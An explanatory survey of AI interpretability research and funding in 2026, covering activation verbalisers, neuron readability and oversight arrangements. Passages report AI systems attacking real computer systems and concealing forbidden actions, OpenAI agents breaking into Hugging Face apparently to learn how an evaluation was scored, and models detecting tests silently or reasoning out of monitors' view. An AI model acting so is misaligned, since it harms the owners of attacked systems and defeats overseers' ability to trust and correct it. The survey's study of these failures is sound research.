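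The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies would score just as well if both used "rabbit" to mean something unrelated. The initial summaries and a penalty on large changes to the verbaliser keep the text readable, but it can still be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about grabbing a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activation. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.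 The steering worked only about half the time, and one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description had identified something relevant to the rhyme, but not a plan that the researchers could edit cleanly.

The method has also solved a practical problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from subtle cues that the user's first language was not English, well before it wrote anything in the other language. One prompt that drew a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In this case the researchers could confirm the explanation by looking at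 the data.

Claims about evaluation awareness are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a check for destructive actions during coding, descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness, as expected. But the same pattern would appear if the verbaliser were only responding to artificial-looking text, so this check cannot show that the model itself had concluded it was being tested.

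In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation behind odd behaviours that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The relative improvement is large, but an auditor that fails this often cannot certify that a model has no hidden motivation.

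### Invented details and hidden words

NLA descriptions often contain false details. In the rhyme example, the description included "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation.

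*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that most of the names in descriptions of Qwen 3.6-27B's activations were false. Adding a reward for names that occur in the source text reduced the problem without losing the information needed for reconstruction. However, the reward only checks for exact matches, and no source text can show whether a description of the model's reasoning is correct.

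*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different training method to make descriptions more accurate, and reports that a decoder built from a model with 4 billion weights did better on larger models' activations than decoders built from those larger models. Accurate descriptions therefore apparently don't depend on special self-knowledge, although Anthropic describes its method as training Claude to explain its own activations.

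*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a more basic objection, text inversion. A verbaliser might reconstruct roughly what text the model was reading and then describe that text, in which case its description would reveal nothing about the model. The paper tested NLAs on twelve models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalisers, trained only on the original models, produced the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word from the text, because it wasn't there, though they might have guessed it from the hints.

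Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used a better control in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and verbalised the difference. If both models read the same text, this removes much of what the text alone contributes. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models. In a separate test with word analogies, the descriptions usually named the answer but rarely the word the researchers had subtracted. An NLA may therefore be better at showing what fine-tuning added than what it removed.

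NLAs also use too much compute for routine monitoring, since they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. The J-lens can scan far more text, and linear probes need even less compute. Google DeepMind suggests monitoring with probes first, because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and investigating only suspicious cases in more depth.

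### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, the team moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current topics include monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

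One reason is that the chain of thought may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, someone who reads only the text will miss more of it. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that future models might go further and reason in vectors instead of words.

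Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An investigator needs to know, for example, whether the model recognised the target as real or believed it was still in an exercise. The answer affects whether developers should change the model's training or the test environment. The transcript may not contain the answer, and asking the model afterwards is unreliable.

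Anthropic's reasons differ somewhat from Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on the slow progress of reverse-engineering, whereas Lindsey stresses how urgently safety teams now need evidence from inside models. Both teams still want to understand models, and Anthropic continues basic research on how they reason and generalise, but a complete decomposition is no longer either team's main goal.

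### The case for basic research

In August 2025, before either announcement, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defended the field against people who think it is impossible or useless. Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He says that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, so AI researchers should be equally ambitious. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the project outright, but not to the results on computational hardness, because a fully specified system can still be very hard to analyse.

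Potts also rejects the view that AI, as an engineering field, can do without theory. He compares this to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. As evidence that analysis can lead to better models, he points out that the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design new alternatives to the transformer. Some of his other examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal study of how networks learn, so they support careful analysis in general more than they support the search for circuits.

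Potts found the objection about safety the hardest to answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to analyse the model's circuits. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is close to the case he had in mind, because a behavioural test failed and the model's activations exposed the failure. But a simple steering vector was enough, so the audit supports Google DeepMind's preference for simple methods at least as well as it supports Potts's call for deeper theory.

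Potts recommends more theoretical work and more concrete successes. He also thinks the field should diversify away from AI safety, which is nearly the opposite of what the two companies have done.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that asking how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, or promised results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI considerably. The examples are also selective, because few people remember the curious researchers whose work led nowhere. Google DeepMind makes a claim only about what an additional researcher should do now. It accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with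 more time and doesn't ask everyone to stop working on it.

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a middle course based on Donald Stokes's argument that research can start from a practical problem and still seek a deep understanding of it. The hope is to find solutions that keep working in new situations, and to know when they will fail.

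For Sonnet 4.5, such a project would begin with the steering vector, then study how the model recognises a test, which parts of the network use that information, and whether subtracting the vector changes anything else. The answers might let researchers predict whether the method will work on the next model before they rely on it. Google DeepMind would accept such a prediction as a proxy task. The two sides still disagree about theories that cannot yet predict anything useful, because Google DeepMind wants to judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks as well. That standard would have helped the team notice earlier that its SAE work was going slowly, but it could also end good basic research before it had time to produce results.

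## October 2026: the dispute over whether single neurons are readable after all

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who started the study of circuits, argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He says that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, and that most neurons in language models are readable too. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, and so avoid the errors these introduce.

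### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network used one neuron for two unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

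*Zoom In* also described a car feature spread over several neurons that otherwise detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought that the network was storing the car in an unlikely combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, so storing the car there would have been pointless. He knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature and recovers it in this way, so the field had relied heavily on one example. The lack of a second example is not strong evidence against such storage, since researchers have traced only a few circuits by hand.

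Cammarata's main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. He retrained the network with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and its training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret. This is a problem for the superposition theory, in which a lack of room makes neurons polysemantic, because the new network had no more room than the old one.

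Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger one different kinds have their own neurons. This partly fits the theory, because the toy networks of 2022 also merged features that often occur together when they lacked room to represent them separately. But the toy networks also gave unrelated features overlapping directions, and Cammarata reports that his networks did not.

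Neurons in other image models seem harder to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and others found near the output of ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an AI model rated how clearly the images generated for each of 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features showed a shared concept. The neurons scored 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the SAE features did substantially better. So even if training can produce an image model with readable neurons, many existing models may not have them.

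### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for language models refer to neuron poles. In the feed-forward layers of many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the layer's input, g and u are two directions fixed by training, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by a, to the residual stream. Because u·h can be negative, so can a, which reverses the direction of the added vector. Each sign of a is called a pole, so every neuron has two.

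Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2% to 4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights. If the same share applied to Domyn Edge, which has about 700,000 poles, 14,000 to 28,000 of them would not yet be understood.

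Counting poles gives a better result than counting neurons would, because a neuron that fires positively for one thing and negatively for something unrelated counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron. This is reasonable, since the sign distinguishes the two for later layers, but it makes the figure hard to compare with those from studies that gave each neuron a single score.

The figure also depends on what counts as related. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call them unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each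 other, so knowing one of them barely helps to predict the others.

Weak activations make the boundary harder to draw. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an analyst has to decide whether to include these. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but were explained by the next word, "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In the samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but he says these samples were relatively small. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

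### How to score a description

A large model has too many neurons for people to read, so researchers have language models describe them, as they do with SAE entries, and then test the descriptions on new text.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simple version of this test, called detection. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into 10 on which the neuron fired and 10 on which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. A language model designed to keep few neurons active at once scored 0.866, which was 43% better than an ordinary model with the same loss, so the ordinary model must have scored about 0.61. This supports Cammarata's view that architecture affects how readable neurons are, but it also shows that the ordinary model's neurons were hard to describe.

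A good detection score can hide a neuron's second function. A description that fits seven of the ten active passages and wrongly accepts no inactive ones scores 0.85, even though it doesn't account for the other three. Drawing the inactive passages from random text also makes the task easier. A neuron that fires only on "Denver" could score well with the description "Colorado", because few random passages mention either.

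Simulation, which researchers also use for SAE entries, is more demanding because the model has to predict how strongly the neuron will fire at each token. Cammarata helped introduce it at OpenAI in 2023, in a project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, automatically described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, treating positive and negative activations separately. In November 2025 its researchers showed that circuits built from neurons could be both sparse and faithful. On questions like the Dallas one, they found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. Interest in neurons had therefore begun to return before Cammarata's essay.

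Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the rise from 1.7% to 90%, but the criterion also changed. The OpenAI figure measured how well descriptions predicted activations, whereas the new one counts how many functions a pole has. The Titanic neuron shows that a poor tool can make a neuron look messy, and the retrained InceptionV1 shows that architecture matters. Because the tools, models and criterion all changed at once, the two percentages cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by applying the new tools to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B.

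### The companion paper and outside tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published Goodfire's technical results on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes, by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

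AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions after running experiments. In the detection test against random text, the descriptions gave 95% accuracy. In the simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, and reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. A model that read the descriptions could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is the most convincing of the three results, because a vague description would not help much in beating so large a sample.

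The results on sparsity are less impressive across other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep at every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The table shows the results for dense models, which have no router.

| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
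|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire had also left one always-on expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, although 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

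Sparse activation is weak evidence against superposition, because neurons that represented many rare features in the toy networks were also inactive most of the time.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ran a more relevant test as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Its automated description, made with Transluce's method, does not mention the name.

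Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. If two unrelated features shared a neuron through superposition, the vector would presumably contain a component for each, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is probably the best evidence so far for Cammarata's view of language models. But the J-lens shows only how a vector affects the words a model tends to produce, so it could miss a second function that has no such effect.

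*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features nearly duplicate single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The transcoders' other features varied with the random starting weights, which suggests that some come from the method rather than the model. But those features also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, so a list of neurons may leave out some of what a model represents.

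In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Since neurons need no extra training or labels, they could be worth trying first. The detection results resemble those for SAEs, which also usually did worse than linear probes.

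### How much a labelled neuron explains

Some readers concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The Chinese technology site Leiphone claimed in a headline that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but that figure comes from the last layer of an image classifier. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings were not a full solution.

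Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics the year before, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper has since weakened the first criticism, but the second remains a serious objection. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He and Cammarata are measuring different things, so his estimate does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%. ARC wants explanations complete enough that an algorithm could use them to predict a network's behaviour. By that standard, a correct label for every neuron would be only a start, because the labels do not describe how the neurons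 work together.

Even if single neurons are readable, much work would remain. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days, and the reader would still not know which neurons had influenced which. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which the essay partly inspired, looks for groups of neurons that produce particular behaviours.

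### What would decide between the two accounts

Both sides could be right about different parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression far more, since the neurons of every layer write to it. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points out that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but people using probes and steering vectors would still have to deal with overlapping directions in the stream.

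Finding more polysemantic neurons would not settle the matter, because they can also arise without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, the pairings should be largely arbitrary and should change when someone retrains the network from different starting weights. If recursive generalization is responsible, the things should be related, and copies of the network saved during training should show the steps between them, as with "iy" and "do it yourself". Researchers could test for relatedness by asking judges to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The shuffled pairs are needed because an imaginative person can find a connection between almost any two things.

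Similar controls matter for the descriptions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to human emotions. They warn that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, as Heap and colleagues found with SAEs. Tigges and colleagues usefully compared neurons with random directions in the same trained model, but running the whole procedure on an untrained model would be a stricter test.

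Another test would be to look for a later neuron that recovers a concept from several neurons that each detect something else. Cammarata says the car circuit has no such neuron. Researchers could patch the whole combination and then each neuron separately. If only the combination carried the concept, and this happened often in language models, descriptions of single neurons would miss an important part of the computation.

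For safety, the choice of text on which neuron descriptions are tested may matter more than their average score. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The descriptions would have to predict the model's behaviour better than a reader could from the prompt alone. inneratom-ai has also announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, but had not published that study when it released its first results on 28 November.

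## Who pays for the research, from 2021 to the present

Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, raised $150 million in February 2026, eight months before his essay appeared. It later reportedly turned down OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Sums like these seem to support a common argument that interpretability will attract plenty of money:

1. People who use AI where mistakes are very costly cannot rely on systems they cannot explain.
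2. Armies and financial firms use AI in this way, and they are rich.
3. They will therefore pay for interpretability research.
4. Their money will bring progress.

Each claim could be wrong even if the ones before it are right. Doctors prescribe lithium, although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown what it does. A bank or an army might likewise accept an AI system that has passed enough tests. If it required an explanation, it might choose a simpler model or a cheap method such as SHAP. If trained networks are anywhere near as hard to analyse as the worst cases in complexity theory, a larger budget would help only a little.

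### Who makes the argument

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. He added that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages. He expected interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations highly.

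*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its February funding round, argues more generally that customers need to be able to design, edit and debug models before they can trust them with important work. Goodfire also complains that people have already integrated AI models into the military, although the models' decisions remain opaque. This weakens the argument, because if the complaint is accurate, armies can evidently rely on systems they cannot explain, or are at least willing to try.

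Amodei and Goodfire both stand to profit if the argument is right. That doesn't make them wrong, but records of who has paid are better evidence than arguments about who should. The partners Goodfire named in February were Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and two biology organisations, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente. None is an army or a bank, although DARPA, the US military's research agency, and several banks have supported their own related work.

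### Companies, foundations and governments

Much of the best-known research came from teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI companies don't normally report what these teams cost. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, but that money paid for the whole company, and outsiders don't know how much went to interpretability. Besides salaries, companies must pay for the large amount of computing power needed to train dictionaries and transcoders for a large model. Company teams can also study their employer's private models, which outsiders usually cannot do, however much funding they have.

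Philanthropists have published more figures, but few cover interpretability alone. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $9.4 million to Redwood Research, where most of the team that analysed GPT-2 small worked. This was general support, so it also paid for other safety research. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months. Several of the 21 research areas it listed involved looking inside models, but they had no separate budget.

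Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a programme devoted to the subject. Its *AI Interpretability* describes support for researchers at universities and non-profits, with a focus on models that deceive or flatter their users. The programme includes a competition between "red" and "blue" teams, in which the blue teams have to detect deceptive behaviour without being told in advance what it is. This is a good use of money, because many interpretability methods have looked impressive only on flaws that the researchers already knew about. Schmidt Sciences does not state the programme's budget. Eric Schmidt also invested in Goodfire's February funding round.

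Governments have contributed smaller amounts. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics examine large open models on shared computers. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for many kinds of research, including interpretability. The project's partners include Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, so adding up all the funders' announcements could count some money twice.

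No reliable total exists for this funding because company budgets, which are probably the largest part, are private, and most of the public figures also cover other research.

### Goodfire's investors and products

Venture capital is easier to follow, because Goodfire does little besides interpretability and announces its funding rounds. It raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei explains the investment by calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning black-box networks into systems that people can understand and steer. He calls this necessary for developing powerful AI responsibly and doesn't mention profit.

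B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The round brought Goodfire's total funding to $209 million, according to Rebecca Torrence's Bloomberg article *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. The two announced rounds account for $200 million of that total.

Goodfire's products changed between the funding rounds. In 2025 it was promoting Ember, a platform that gave customers direct access to the features inside a model. By February 2026 it was offering what it calls a model design environment, which customers can use to shape a model's training, monitor the finished model and extract scientific knowledge from it. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by using interpretability during training. It also identified a new class of biomarkers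 for detecting Alzheimer's disease by analysing a biological model built by Prima Mente.

The Alzheimer's result points to a source of money that the funding argument leaves out. A laboratory that wants new biomarkers is paying to learn something the model has picked up from data, rather than for assurance that the model is safe to rely on. It can check the answer with ordinary experiments. Such laboratories could pay for interpretability even if every bank and army decided that testing was enough.

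The February round shows that some investors expect a large market for interpretability, but it doesn't show that a market of paying customers already exists. At that time, Goodfire was still looking for what it called "a few select design partners".

### The security breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer as well as write text. The independent evaluator METR later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* recounts that groups of agents from leading firms disrupted the public internet that summer, often without the companies knowing, and that this left the industry eager for better oversight.

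According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained to work on long tasks had also failed during internal use, in ways that none of the tests before deployment had caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then wrote new tests, improved its training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. None of these measures requires understanding the network's internals, so a developer whose system fails unexpectedly doesn't necessarily turn to interpretability first.

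But better monitoring doesn't explain why a model did something. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled that summer to understand how its AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile its leaders, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The breaches therefore created fairly direct demand for Goodfire's technology, which is meant to explain why models do what they do.

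The breaches were probably only one reason for the talks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If most neurons are readable, a company that knows how to read them might be worth buying even if nothing has gone wrong.

OpenAI considered paying $5 billion for Goodfire, more than four times its February valuation. The only account of why the talks ended is second-hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This could mean that the founders thought they would do more good as an independent company, or that they expected a higher price later. Mowshowitz doesn't say which. Since no sale took place, the $5 billion shows how much OpenAI wanted the company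 and its researchers, but nobody has spent that money on interpretability.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three non-profit or research organisations (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company as "embedded assessors" (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI says the agreements also fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

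Goodfire's role is unusual for an assessor. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers will use the company's platform to analyse OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. They will report primarily to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Apollo Research, by contrast, has a team of six people and four months to test specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for working against their developers, and it will publish two reports. Mowshowitz comments that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, though he quotes no terms about payment.

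Critics say the programme offers much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these criticisms and the company's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

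The restrictions matter less for Goodfire than for an organisation that has to judge OpenAI from outside. An interpretability company mainly needs the models themselves, including copies saved during training. OpenAI says assessors will get model checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment requires them. This access could be worth more to Goodfire than a fee, since researchers outside the big companies have had to study open models and hope that the results carry over. The arrangement is awkward because Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, owns part of Goodfire, although OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

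Goodfire's most prominent partner, OpenAI, builds AI and wanted to understand its own accidents. Under the funding argument, demand was expected to come from the people who use AI. Those users could give developers a reason to pay for explanations, for example if a bank refused to buy an unpredictable model. But in OpenAI's case the reported cause was an embarrassing breach rather than a customer's demand for an explanation.

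### Whether the field is well-funded

Goodfire's $209 million is a lot of money for a research company about two years old, but it is much less than the industry spends on building models.

| Sum | Amount | Compared with Goodfire's total funding |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4, according to Altman in 2023 | More than $100 million | At least half |
| Smallest of the 19 largest start-up funding rounds of July 2026 | $300 million | 1.4 times |
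| Largest start-up funding round of July 2026 | More than $2.8 billion | More than 13 times |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with partners, as planned in January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | About 2,400 times |

The two figures for July 2026 come from AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026). The list covers every industry, including nuclear reactors and drugs, though AI companies dominate it. A single round equal to all the money Goodfire has ever raised from investors would have been too small to make the list. Stargate would spend that amount in about 15 hours at its planned rate. The figure for GPT-4 is old, and the leading models of 2026 presumably cost much more to train.

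Templeton and colleagues expected that, with their methods, finding a full dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model had. If the same is true of GPT-4, a full dictionary for it would cost well over $100 million. A company with Goodfire's budget could perhaps afford to do this once, but would have little left for anything else.

The field looks much better funded when measured per researcher. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $209 million would support 100 people for about four years. At the same rate, the National Science Foundation's $9 million would support 18 people for one year. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people work on mechanistic interpretability full-time, partly because many are students or interns and partly because researchers disagree about what belongs to the field. But unlike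 most branches of computer science, the field has had a start-up worth over $1 billion devoted to it.

The field is well funded compared with other academic research on how neural networks work, but not compared with the cost of the networks themselves. The second comparison matters more for anyone who hopes that researchers' understanding will keep up with new models.

### Whether companies pay because it improves their products

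Many interpretability researchers chose the field to make AI safer. A 2024 essay posted on AI safety forums suggested that their employers might have another reason to pay them. It compared their work to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The scientists could believe they were working on a great exploration, but landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, the essay argued, researchers who study neural networks to make AI safer also give companies tools for finding inefficiencies in their models, which would bring better models, and their dangers, sooner.

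The essay's main example was Hyena, an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism. Its designers had said that tests inspired by mechanistic interpretability helped guide the design. Potts later used similar examples to argue in the field's favour.

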